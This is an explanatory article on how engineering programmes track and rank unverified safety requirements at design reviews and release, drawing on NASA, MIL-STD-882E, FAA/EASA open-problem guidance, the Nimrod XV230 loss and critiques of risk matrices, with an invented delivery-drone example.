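# Handling unverified safety requirements at design reviews and release decisions

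## Requirements, verification and the reviews that commit a programme

A safety requirement is a property that a system must have before people can reasonably rely on it. For example, a train's brakes must stop it within a set distance, and a boiler's valve must open before the pressure becomes dangerous. Engineers must show that the system has this property, and doing so takes specialists, test equipment and often a finished machine. Programmes therefore reach decisions to build, buy or fly while some safety requirements are still unproven. Many of these decisions follow a design review, which is a formal examination of a design against set criteria before a programme moves on. The last decision is whether to release the system for use.

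Much of the vocabulary comes from large government programmes. *NASA Systems Engineering Processes and Requirements* (NASA, 2023) sets out definitions and reviews that bind the agency's projects until 2028. Other industries take similar steps under other names.

An invented programme on a smaller scale makes the terms easier to follow. A company is developing a drone that carries parcels to houses. Three of its safety requirements read, in shorthand:

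- R1: the parachute opens in time after a loss of power.
- R2: a battery fire stays inside its casing.
- R3: the drone injures someone in fewer than one landing in a million.

The company has yet to verify any of them, for a different reason in each case.

### Requirements and proof

A requirement is a property that a system must have, stated so that engineers can check whether the system has it. NASA asks for each requirement to be a clear, correct, feasible and unambiguous "shall" statement, and for the statements in a set not to conflict. Written in full, R1 would therefore give a number, as in "the parachute shall open within N seconds of a loss of power". A wish not yet in this form, such as "the drone should be safe around people", is an expectation, and R3 is one requirement that the company might derive from it.

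Verification means showing that the system meets a requirement. Engineers have four methods, which they can combine, and NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* gives simple examples of some of them. In an inspection, someone examines the product, for example to check that the arming pin carries a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight". In a demonstration, someone uses the product or a mock-up to show that it meets the requirement, as when a pilot sits in a dummy cockpit and reaches for every control. A test, unlike a demonstration, gathers detailed data. The drone company would test R1 by cutting the power in flight and recording how long the parachute took to open. In an analysis, engineers predict compliance from calculations or from results on smaller parts of the system.

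Validation means showing that the product serves its purpose, judged against what its users and other affected people expect of it. NASA sums up verification with the question "Did I build the product right" and validation with "Am I building the right product". The drone could pass every test of R1, and so be verified against it, but still come down under its parachute in the middle of a busy road. Validation in a real street would expose this problem. NASA advises using analysis for validation when no prototype or finished product is available. Verification is limited in the same way, so early in a programme much of the evidence can only be prediction.

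### From concept to operation

NASA divides a spaceflight project into seven phases. In the first, concept studies produce ideas and test whether they are feasible. The second settles the main requirements and the architecture, meaning the major parts and how they fit together. The third is preliminary design, which includes prototypes of whatever is new. The remaining four are final design and fabrication; assembly, testing and launch; operation; and closeout.

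Project phases are separated by key decision points, where a designated official, the decision authority, decides whether the project proceeds. The official may attach conditions with a time limit, send the project back to correct its deficiencies, or end it. Reviews supply the evidence for these decisions. NASA ties each review to the maturity of the design, so a project holds it when the entrance criteria are satisfied, not because a scheduled date has arrived. NASA's *SEH 6.0 Crosscutting Technical Management* warns against holding reviews solely to meet contractual or scheduling incentives, which suggests that this is a known temptation.

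The table lists what each main review clears a project to do, as defined in NASA's handbook, and the minimum verification that NASA's rules require at that review.

| Review | What it clears the project to do | Minimum on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | Start detailed design | A verification plan under formal change control |
| Critical design review | Build, assemble and test at full scale | None (the minimum is the detailed design) |
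| System integration review | Join the parts into a system | Initial results |
| System acceptance review | Ship the system to its launch or operating site | None on the minimum list |
| Operational readiness review | Put the system and its crews into operation | Preliminary results |
| Flight readiness review | Fly | Results under formal change control, and final certification |

The critical design review releases the money for full-scale building, yet the minimum list includes no verification results at that point. Projects will usually have some data by then, because engineers build and test trial units during final design, but the rules set no minimum for results until there is hardware to integrate. Requirements are therefore normally unverified for most of a programme's life. The rules do require a verification plan early. Before the 2023 revision, they required verification results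 without saying when the plan had to be in place; NASA then made the plan due at the preliminary design review. *Project Management for Space Flight Systems* (2025), a directive of NASA's Ames Research Center, follows the same pattern, with the plan due at preliminary design and the verification report at the mission or flight readiness review.

A commitment point is a decision after which changing course costs much more or is impossible. NASA's clearest financial example comes at the end of preliminary design, when NASA says the project and the agency commit to meeting the objectives for a given cost and schedule. For projects with lifetime costs above $250 million, the agency makes that commitment to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget. Under *NID 7120 148*, a NASA interim directive on spaceflight projects, the official who approves a project for implementation thereby commits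 to its cost plan. Significant design changes grow steadily more expensive from about the end of preliminary design.

Passing a review can commit a programme to spending money or, more seriously, to putting people at risk. When the drone company passes its critical design review, it pays for the steel mould for thousands of battery casings, and a flaw found afterwards means buying a new mould. When it passes the last review, its drones fly over people, and no later decision can undo an injury. A programme can also commit itself outside a review. A buyer who signs a contract for parts with a long delivery time may bind the company months before any review board meets.

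An open item is anything a review records as unfinished, undecided or unverified. The nearest NASA term is "lien", an unsatisfied requirement or task that the project must resolve within an assigned time. NASA counts a review as complete if the project has closed its liens or has an adequate and timely plan for closing them. Which items a board should allow to stay open depends on the success criteria for that review.

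### Four states that "unverified" can hide

Marking a requirement "unverified" means only that there is no proof that the requirement has been met. The label can cover quite different situations, and a programme that treats them alike will put its effort in the wrong place.

R1 is the simplest case, a test that nobody has run. The company knows what the parachute has to do and how to check it, but lacks a test date, an expendable drone and the money for both. The remedy is to run the test, but it is hard to fit in before the commitment that depends on it.

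R2 looks better on paper because it has some test evidence, but that evidence is weak and R2 may be in a worse position. The company set one battery on fire and the casing contained the flames, but that casing was a prototype with thicker walls than the moulded one the company plans to sell. NASA has graded terms for test hardware that apply here. A "breadboard" shows that a function works, without regard to form or fit, and gives no definitive information about performance in service, while an "engineering unit" resembles the final product as closely as possible. The test environment also matters. NASA defines a "relevant environment" as the part of real operating conditions that stresses the risky aspects of a design. A battery that burns on a bench in still air may behave differently in the airflow of a moving drone, and one fire is little evidence of how batteries vary.

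So the company has to work out how the earlier test fell short before it burns another battery. Repeating the test in the same thick casing would show how batteries vary, but not how the thinner walls affect the result. NASA also cautions that changes in design or environment can invalidate earlier analysis, so a requirement that was properly verified can become unverified again, though it may still be recorded as "passed".

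Other requirements have no agreed value. Engineers mark a missing value TBD, "to be determined", and a provisional one TBR, "to be resolved". R1 had no agreed value early in the programme, because the company had not yet decided how low the drone would fly and so did not know how many seconds the parachute had. NASA expects a project to have acceptance criteria for each requirement before verification starts. If the drone company had run its test without one, it would have measured a time without knowing whether the parachute had passed, and would have been tempted to set the limit at whatever time the parachute achieved. Someone with the authority to set the value has to decide it, usually after a study of how the system will operate, and more testing may inform that decision but cannot replace it.

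R3 has a value but no available method of verification. To show by flying that injuries occur in fewer than one landing in a million, the company would need millions of landings, far more than it can make before release. Inspection would not show whether the drone meets the requirement, and an analysis would be only as good as its assumptions about people, weather and failures. If the company entered R3 in the test schedule beside R1, it would set a date it could not meet. It has to change something else, which could be the wording of the requirement, the places where the drone may land, the kind of evidence it will accept, or the amount of risk it is willing to carry.

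R3 is arguably a faulty requirement by NASA's standards, because the agency's process for validating requirements includes checking that each one is individually verifiable. The company could delete it on those grounds, but that would not make the people beneath the drone any safer. "Available" is also relative, since R3 would begin to look like R1 if the company had a larger fleet and several more years.

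A requirement can be in more than one of these states. If nobody has decided how long the casing must hold back a fire, R2 has both weak evidence and a missing value, and the company should set the value before it pays for another test.

A requirement that the system is known to fail belongs in none of these groups. Suppose the company runs the parachute test and the parachute opens a second too late. The system is now known to fail R1. NASA calls a product "nonconforming" when somebody has identified that it does not meet its documented requirements. The company can then repair the design, change the requirement or seek a waiver, which is a documented authorisation not to meet a requirement that is already under formal control. A waiver for an untested parachute would excuse a failure that may not exist, and the company would probably stop looking for it. Recording a failed test as "still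 open" would make a known failure look like missing evidence. NASA's term "lien" does not separate the two conditions, since a requirement that is "not satisfied" could be either unverified or known to fail.

### Waiting and proceeding

Waiting until every requirement is verified can delay a programme and strain its budget. NASA says in its rules that engineering rigour "cannot be sacrificed for schedules and budgets", but in the same paragraph it says that technical risk "will be consciously and deliberately traded against budget and schedule". These statements are compatible only if someone decides whether to proceed knowing which requirements are still unverified and how waiting would affect the budget and schedule.

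The consequences of waiting for proof differ across the drone's three requirements. For R1, waiting means a delay of a few weeks and perhaps a broken drone. R2 cannot, as things stand, be fully proved before the company commits, because a representative fire test needs moulded casings, the casings need the mould, and the critical design review releases the money for the mould. The company can look for a cheaper way to make a few realistic casings, but it will still have to spend some money before it has all the evidence. For R3, waiting for proof by flight would mean never releasing the drone, because the landings that could provide the proof happen only once the drone is in use.

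If the programme proceeds without an answer, it carries the open question as a risk, whether or not anyone has said so. NASA reserves the phrase "acceptable risk" for one that the project, its governing council and its customers understand and have agreed to, so that no further specific action is required. The risk from an open requirement that nobody raised at a review does not meet that definition, but the hardware still gets built. The company accepts the chance of having to scrap a mould if it pays for one while R2 is open, and the chance of a drone burning on somebody's roof if it starts deliveries before R2 is closed.

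## Recording what has not been verified

A review board can weigh an unverified requirement only if a record shows what is missing. Programmes keep several such records because gaps are found in different ways. An engineer working through the requirements may find a test that nobody has run, a reviewer may spot a flaw in a test report, and a safety analyst may identify a hazard that no requirement covers. The records overlap, and an item can be closed in one while still open in another.

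### Requirements, missing values and review comments

The verification matrix is a table with one row for each requirement. Under NASA's handbook, it includes only "shall" statements, each of which should have a unique identifier and a reference to its source document. Each row also lists the verification method, success criterion, evidence and status. NASA advises engineers to choose the verification method while writing the requirement. If the drone company does this for R3, it will find out long before anyone tries to book a test that it has no method to enter.

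The evidence entry should identify the hardware version as well as the test report. Otherwise the row for R2 could read "test, passed" when only the prototype casing has been tested.

For missing values, NASA prefers a best estimate marked TBR to a bare TBD. The project should record the estimate's rationale, the work needed to settle it, the person responsible and a deadline, and should keep a complete list of TBDs and TBRs with the requirements. NASA's own documents do not always include this much detail. NASA's *Safety Review Process* (2015), which covers equipment bound for the International Space Station, lists its own unresolved points, such as whether the station's safety rules for computer-controlled systems apply to experiments. The list has columns for the number, section and description but none for an owner or a date, though NASA may track those elsewhere. Editors delete each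 entry once it is resolved, so the list keeps no history.

Reviewers add their own entries. A reviewer uses a request for action (RFA) to ask the project to do something, such as run another analysis, and a RID to report a specific fault in the material under review. NASA expands "RID" as both "review item discrepancy" and "review item disposition", and the form tends to include both the reviewer's description of the fault and the board's decision on it. The forms usually identify the document, the problem, a suggested remedy, the reviewer, the person who must respond and a due date.

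Closing a reviewer's comment does not verify the requirement behind it. Suppose a reviewer points out that the company burned its battery in the wrong casing. The company promises to repeat the test, and the board accepts the promise and closes the discrepancy. R2 is still unverified, and unless somebody corrects the matrix, the problem is recorded only in a list of closed comments. The space station programme tracks review actions and verifications separately. At the final safety review, an equipment provider must show that it has closed the actions from earlier reviews, but it may still have unfinished verifications, which it lists in a separate log.

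### Hazards and their controls

A hazard record lists what could hurt people, so it can include dangers that no requirement addresses. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, requires a "closed-loop" hazard tracking system, which follows each hazard through to a recorded outcome. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended issue of the standard from September 2023 as current.

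In the 2012 issue, the minimum entry includes the hazard, the accident it could cause (a "mishap" in the standard), its status and any risk acceptances. It also lists the mitigations engineers identified, the ones they selected and the verification that these reduced the risk. Each entry holds several risk assessments, which combine a severity with a probability. The initial assessment is a fixed baseline, and the target is the level the programme manager plans to reach. An event assessment covers one configuration of the system during one event, such as a test or the first operational use, so a hazard may need several event assessments.

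This separation is useful for unverified requirements. Until the company has verified R2, the low fire risk it expects from the casing is only a target. If an analyst entered that figure as the risk of next week's flight, they would be treating the casing as if it had passed a test that nobody has run.

The minimum entry has no field for the person who must act. Task 106, which a customer can add to the contract, includes that field. It also calls for the hardware or software version, the related requirements, the cause of the hazard and a log of every change to the entry. Neither list includes a due date. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on these fields, Thacker (2012) proposed a fuller record with an estimated completion date for mitigations. Thacker also recommended describing each hazard by its source, mechanism and outcome. For R2, the source would be a burning battery, the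 mechanism flames escaping through the casing, and the outcome a house fire. A reader can then see which step the casing is supposed to prevent.

NASA has a narrower record, the safety verification tracking log, for verification work that is still unfinished late in a programme. Space station equipment goes through safety reviews in three phases, and its hazard reports set out the causes of each hazard, the controls on it and how engineers will verify those controls. Completed verifications are recorded in the hazard reports. Any verification still unfinished when the equipment's provider prepares its reports for the third phase goes into the log. NASA intends the log to track each open verification until all of them are complete.

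An entry in the station log typically contains:

- the number and title of the hazard report, and the number of the cause or control;
- the verification method and its status;
- any constraint on ground operations;
- whether the item needs independent verification;
- the scheduled and actual completion dates.

The provider needs approval from the chair of the safety review panel to move an item to the log. If an open item constrains ground operations, the provider must mark it as a constraint and explain why ground work can safely start. The log thus links missing evidence to the operation that depends on it, which a plain list of unfinished tests would not do. The station programme also uses the log for equipment that flies again. The provider must determine which earlier verifications to reopen, and those return to the log as open items.

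The log is useful only if it is current. For payloads, NASA (2020) required updates at least weekly after the third safety review, and more often when open items would delay an operation. The project manager also had to make the log available to every safety authority and official affected by its items. The directive was due to expire in April 2025.

### Gaps in a safety argument

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, where each claim is a "goal". The top goal might be that a drone is safe enough to deliver parcels in a particular suburb. Narrower goals, such as "a battery fire stays inside its casing", go beneath it, and each branch should end in evidence. A small hollow diamond beneath a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has not yet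 supported it.

The diagram shows which claims a gap affects. A diamond under R3 means that the claim about injuries on landing has no support, and neither does any higher claim that relies on it. But the notation has no standard place for an owner or a deadline, so each diamond needs a matching entry in a register. The notation can also make weak evidence look complete. R2 would have no diamond, because the company can attach its one fire test to the goal, and a reader would have to open the test report to learn about the thicker casing.

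### Open problem reports in aviation

Aviation regulators have worked out in some detail what a developer should do about problems that remain when a product is ready for approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), usually cited as AC 20-189, covers airborne electronic systems and their software where a fault could contribute to a failure condition that regulators rate as Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic (the two milder ratings are Minor and No Safety Effect). The guidance is voluntary, and developers may propose other ways to show that they comply with the regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s counterpart, *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020), has almost the same text, with added explanations that are often more helpful than the rules themselves.

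A problem report records unexpected behaviour, a departure from the development process, or a deficiency in the project's data, such as a missing requirement. The report is "recorded" once someone has documented the problem and "classified" once someone has put it in a category. It becomes "resolved" when the developer has corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the remedy, and "closed" only after a formal review confirms that the remedy works. Any report that is not closed at the time of approval, including a resolved one, is an open problem report.

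Both regulators set the same four classes as a minimum.

| Class, highest priority first | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Significant | An actual or potential effect that may lead to a Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic failure condition, or may affect compliance with operating rules |
| Functional | An actual or potential effect on a function of the product, system or equipment |
| Process | A departure from the development process that cannot affect safety or function |
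| Life-cycle data | A deficiency in the project's data that has no link to a process failure |

Each report gets one class. If more than one fits, the developer must use the one with the highest priority, so that a dangerous fault that is also a documentation error isn't filed as a documentation error.

EASA applies this rule to a requirement that a developer has not completely verified because of a lapse in its process. It says to file the report under "Significant" or "Functional" rather than "Process", even though a procedure went wrong, because nobody yet knows whether the system meets the requirement and so nobody can rule out an effect on safety or function. By the same reasoning, the drone company could not treat its fire test in the wrong casing as only a mistake in test procedure.

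Classification is harder for a company that makes only one component, because the effect of a fault may depend on the aircraft around it, which the supplier may never have seen. In EASA's example, a loss of thrust is a Minor effect for the engine manufacturer but may be much more serious for the aircraft. Unless the manufacturer can confirm that the effect on the aircraft will be no worse than Minor, it classifies the report as "Significant". In general, a supplier must choose "Significant" whenever the class could be either "Functional" or "Significant" depending on the installation.

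The rule makes sense because choosing too mild a class is riskier than choosing one that is too severe. The aircraft manufacturer can lower a class that is too severe after spending some time on the problem, since the guidance allows different parties to classify the same report differently. But if the supplier's class is too mild, the problem escapes the stricter rule that applies to significant reports before approval, and the manufacturer may not look at it closely. For similar reasons, a supplier may count a mitigation that another company controls only after validating it with that company. For example, a supplier of motor controllers could not assume that every drone using them has a parachute.

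After classifying a report, the developer assesses whether the problem calls for limits on the equipment's functions or restrictions on its operation. The developer also checks whether the problem is related to other open reports, because two faults that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For significant and functional reports, the developer must also find the underlying technical cause.

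The developer should then resolve, before approval, any significant problem for which it has no sufficient mitigation or justification. A significant problem may stay open in an approved aircraft if the developer can show that its effect on safety is acceptable, perhaps because a restriction keeps the aircraft out of the conditions in which the fault occurs. The guidance does not define "sufficient", so the decision depends a good deal on the judgement of the developer and, where it is consulted, the regulator.

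The last step is a summary report for the companies affected, which the regulator can also request. For each open problem it gives an identifier, the affected part or process, a title and description, the conditions in which the problem occurs, its class and its known links to other problems. The wording has to be clear to the companies that receive it. The remaining content depends on the class:

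- For a significant problem, the report describes the mitigations or justifications that make the effect acceptable, and any limits on function or operation.
- For a functional problem, it explains what reduces the safety effect to Minor or none, and again gives any limits.
- For a process problem, it describes how far the developer departed from the process.
- For any problem outside the top two classes, it justifies the conclusion that the error cannot affect safety or function.

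The last of these discourages developers from filing awkward reports under the milder classes. Equipment that the FAA authorises separately from any aircraft is an exception. Its maker may omit process and data problems that the installer does not need to know about, as long as the FAA can still see them on request. The summary describes the product at the moment of approval and has no required field for an owner or a due date. A programme that wants to close the remaining problems afterwards needs both fields.

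### The drone's register

The drone company can combine the useful parts of these records in one register. The register needs the success criterion from the verification matrix, the owner and deadline that NASA wants for a TBR, the hardware version from Task 106, and the tracking log's link to a blocked operation. Its entries at the critical design review might look like this.

| Requirement | Evidence so far | Why it is open | Next step | Owner and deadline | What depends on it |
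|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: the parachute opens within N seconds of a loss of power | None | Nobody has run the test | Cut the power in flight and record the opening time | Head of flight test; before the release review | Any flight over people |
| R2: a battery fire stays inside its casing | One fire, contained by a prototype casing with thicker walls, in still air | The evidence does not represent the product | Find a way to make a few thin-walled casings, then burn batteries in them in moving air | Battery engineer; proposal before the mould order | The mould order, then any flight over people or houses |
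| R3: fewer than one landing in a million injures someone | None that could establish the rate | No method can verify it in the time available | Propose a change to the wording, the landing sites or the evidence, or ask for a decision on the risk | Chief engineer; proposal before the release review | Release |

The register gives the reason each requirement is open, because a status column would have read "open" for all three. R3 has a deadline for a proposal but no test date. The entry for R2 includes a warning for the person who signs the mould order, who may not be responsible for fire safety and may never read the test report. Each entry still needs a risk ranking from a risk matrix, a grid of severity against probability.

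### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 service personnel on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that it started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

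BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. According to the Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard behind the loss of XV230 was among them, yet BAE Systems presented the work as complete.

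Somebody had therefore noticed the hazard and recorded it with a status that correctly showed the work was unfinished. In the FAA's terms, an unclassified hazard has not moved past the first of the four states. But the status had no effect on whether the job counted as done. Anyone reading the safety case as a finished document would have had to count the open entries to find out how much was missing.

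The US practices would have made this harder to overlook. MIL-STD-882E gives the customer access to the contractor's hazard records, and a summary in the FAA's style would have listed each open problem with its class and the reasons for tolerating it. But someone still has to read the list and be willing to act on it. The Review found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and people who believed this treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, the MAA's *MASSC*, now uses the Nimrod to illustrate common pitfalls.

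## Ranking open gaps by risk

The drone company's register lists three open requirements but does not show which matters most. Engineers usually rank such gaps by severity and probability together. For example, the risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, assigns a risk level to each combination of the two. The FAA's classes for open problems depend only on a problem's effect.

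### The military's risk matrix

The 2012 issue of the Department of Defense standard defines four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could lead to any one of the results listed in that category's row.

| Severity | Harm to people | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
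| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Less than $100,000 |

The standard has six probability levels. Its binding part defines them in words. For example, "Remote" means unlikely but possible in the life of an item. An appendix gives example numerical ranges.

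| Probability | Example band | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
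| Improbable (E) | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F) | Hazard no longer present | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

An engineer writes the two ratings together as a code and reads the risk level from the cell. A hazard that could kill someone but has a Remote probability is coded 1D, which is a Serious risk. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to the last row.

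Each probability band needs a unit of exposure, such as one flight hour or the life of one drone, and the choice of unit can change the rating. Suppose a drone injures someone in one landing in two million, which comfortably meets R3. Per landing, that is Improbable. If the drone makes 5,000 landings in its life, the lifetime chance is 1 in 400, which is Occasional. For a fatal injury, the risk level would be Medium per landing and High over the drone's life. The department requires programmes to document their numerical definitions, so a reader can at least notice when the choice of unit affects the rating.

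The probability and severity ratings must also describe the same outcome. In a companion presentation to Thacker's, Robert Smith reported that a fleet of about 20,000 armoured vehicles had 751 rollovers in just under five years. Twenty-one of those rollovers killed 32 Americans. Smith rated the probability Occasional. Dividing the number of rollovers by the size of the fleet gives about 4% for any rollover, which would be Probable, and about 0.1% for a fatal one, which is Occasional.

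### Initial, target and event risk

A hazard record contains three risk assessments. The initial risk is the baseline, the target risk is the planned level, and the event risk covers one configuration during one event, so it can differ greatly for the same machine. When the drone company cuts the power over an empty field, it can lose only one drone worth far less than $100,000, so the event risk is at most Medium even if the parachute usually fails. Over a busy street, the severity would be Catastrophic. Karen Gill explained in another companion to Thacker's talk that officials should accept each risk at its current level when a system enters service. That level may be worse than the target if some mitigations are missing or unverified.

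The previous edition of the standard also used "residual mishap risk", the risk remaining once a programme had applied or exhausted every mitigation. In a talk alongside Thacker's, Lucy Rodriguez gave two reasons for dropping the term. First, since March 2007 the department had required someone to accept the risk each time before people, equipment or the environment were exposed to a known hazard, whereas residual risk had to be accepted at only one point. Second, the term encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to reduce the risk further.

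Elsewhere, "residual risk" is still a common name for the risk left after the mitigations in place. For an open requirement, "in place" is unclear, because the company can install a parachute on every drone without knowing whether it opens in time.

### Mitigations without evidence

A risk rating that relies on an untested mitigation is a prediction that the mitigation will work. The Department of Defense requires programmes to verify that each selected mitigation has been implemented and works. It also specifies what risk rating to give software when its safety work is unfinished.

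Past records don't reliably predict how often new software will fail, so the department starts from the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has. The most critical software needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If any of that work is incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. The code that releases the drone's parachute would probably fall in this class, because it acts by itself and nobody has time to intervene.

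The US Air Force's bulletin AWB-150A applies similar logic to aircraft modifications. If an office presents no evidence that a modification keeps wiring apart from hydraulic lines, the design counts as non-compliant. The hazard is the lack of separation, and the office rates the severity and probability of the uncontrolled fire that could result. The drone company could rate its untested parachute the same way, but it should still record the parachute as "untested" rather than "failed" in its register.

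Early in a programme almost nothing is verified, so rating every unverified mitigation as absent would score nearly every hazard as if nobody had designed any protection, even though many of the mitigations probably work to some extent. One alternative is to score each hazard twice, once with the mitigation working and once with it absent.

### The drone scored twice

The following calculation uses invented probabilities for illustration, and double scoring is not part of MIL-STD-882E. The unit of exposure is the life of one drone. The accident is the death of someone on the ground, so the severity is always Catastrophic.

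Suppose one drone in ten loses power over people during its life, and without a parachute one such fall in 50 kills someone. A working parachute prevents 99% of those deaths. Suppose also that one drone in 500 has a battery fire, and without the casing one such fire in 50 kills someone. A working casing prevents 95% of those deaths.

| Requirement | Mitigation | Chance of a death in one drone's life | Code and level |
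|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Parachute absent | 1 in 500 | 1C, High |
| R1 | Parachute working | 1 in 50,000 | 1D, Serious |
| R2 | Casing absent | 1 in 25,000 | 1D, Serious |
| R2 | Casing working | 1 in 500,000 | 1D, Serious |

The missing evidence for R1 would determine whether its risk is High or Serious. In a fleet of 1,000 drones, that means two expected deaths or 0.02. R2 has the same code in both rows, even though the casing cuts the risk twentyfold, because the Remote band covers a factor of 1,000. The expected deaths in the fleet are 0.04 without the casing and 0.002 with it. On these figures, the missing evidence leaves a range of expected deaths about 50 times as wide for R1 as for R2, which the codes alone don't show.

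Until the company has the evidence, it should use the "absent" rows as the event risk of a delivery flight and treat the "working" rows as targets. The "absent" row is not always the worst case, because a parachute that opens by mistake would bring down a healthy drone.

R2's rating also depends heavily on which accident the company scores. Most contained fires would destroy only the drone, a Negligible loss. At one drone in 500, that outcome rates 4C, or Low, and if the company recorded only that outcome, the ranking would omit the rare deaths. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* uses fire to illustrate this difficulty, since the result can range from no harm to several deaths. The ministry also advises against using a matrix to judge whether a system meets a numerical target, so the company should not use one to settle R3. The company also can't score R3 twice, because R3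 has no single mitigation to remove.

The spread between the two scores measures uncertainty rather than risk. If years of records put the chance of an accident at 1 in 500, the hazard is dangerous but well understood, and another test would hardly change the rating. The chance of a death in R1 could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000, and testing could narrow that range. A single code cannot express the range, so the UK Ministry of Defence suggests showing uncertain risks on the matrix with error bars. R1's bar would run from 1D to 1C.

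One successful test would barely shorten that bar. Smith's presentation includes a case of 577 trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, that result shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 190. By the same calculation, the company would need about 300 successful openings in a row to support its figure of 99 in 100.

### Failure mode scores

Many manufacturers use another method, failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways each part could fail and score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how likely the planned checks are to miss it). They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000.

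Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores can put faults in the wrong order. A brake failure that scores 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection gets 80, while an air-conditioning fault that scores 5 on each scale gets 125 and ranks higher. The scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not amounts. A severity of 10 is not twice a severity of 5, and multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, also objects that the severity scale mixes annoyances with safety failures, and that easier detection can greatly reduce the product without reducing the hazard.

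The detection score needs particular care when a requirement is still open. If the company gives R1 a good score because it plans to test the parachute, R1 moves down the list before anyone has run the test.

Arithmetic on ranks can make sense if each step up the scale multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor. In an International Maritime Organization matrix that the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces, analysts add a frequency index to a severity index, and the total represents the logarithm of the risk. Adding the logarithms of frequency and severity is equivalent to multiplying frequency by severity, so the totals put risks in roughly the right order.

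The car industry moved away from the risk priority number in 2019, when American and German industry bodies published a joint handbook on failure mode analysis. Its "action priority" tables assign a High, Medium or Low priority to each combination of the three scores, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. This removes the multiplication, but engineers still choose the scores by judgement and can disagree about them.

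### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) makes the best-known case against risk matrices. It found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an older edition of the military standard. One system leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably fit the highest frequency rating, but the small one has negligible severity and is rated Medium, while the large one is rated High. Over a week, the small leak releases 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

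MIL-STD-882E permits larger ranking reversals. With its example bands, a $10 million loss with a probability of two in a million is rated 1D, or Serious, and has an expected cost of $20. A $900,000 loss with a probability of nine in a thousand is rated 3C, or Medium, and has an expected cost of $8,100. A programme that handled risks in rank order would address the $10 million loss first, although the other risk's expected cost is about 400 times as high.

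A firm that a $10 million loss would bankrupt may reasonably rank that loss first, even if other losses have a higher expected cost. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk depends on how the decision-maker values the possible outcomes. On this view, a matrix is meaningless if someone other than the decision-maker chose its colours and scores.

Risk matrices do worst when severe accidents are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes a simple case from Cox, which the following numbers illustrate. Suppose frequency and severity are each rated from 0 to 1, ratings below 0.5 count as low, and the two ratings always add up to 0.75. Two low ratings make a Low risk, and one low and one high make a Medium risk. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is Medium, but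 its risk, the product of the two, is only 0.035. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is Low, but its risk is 0.14. Every Medium hazard in this set carries less risk than every Low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

No choice of colours can remove all such errors, because points of equal risk lie on a curve when severity is plotted against probability, while the cells of a matrix have straight sides. Cox therefore required only that every risk in the top level exceed every risk in the bottom one. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that, under this requirement, a top-level cell cannot share an edge with a bottom-level cell, so the matrix needs at least three levels.

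MIL-STD-882E meets that condition for financial losses if a programme uses the example bands. The expected loss is at least $10,000 in its High cells and below $1,000 in its Low cells. But a Medium risk can range from almost nothing to nearly $100,000, so a board can rely much more on the difference between High and Low than on the one between Serious and Medium.

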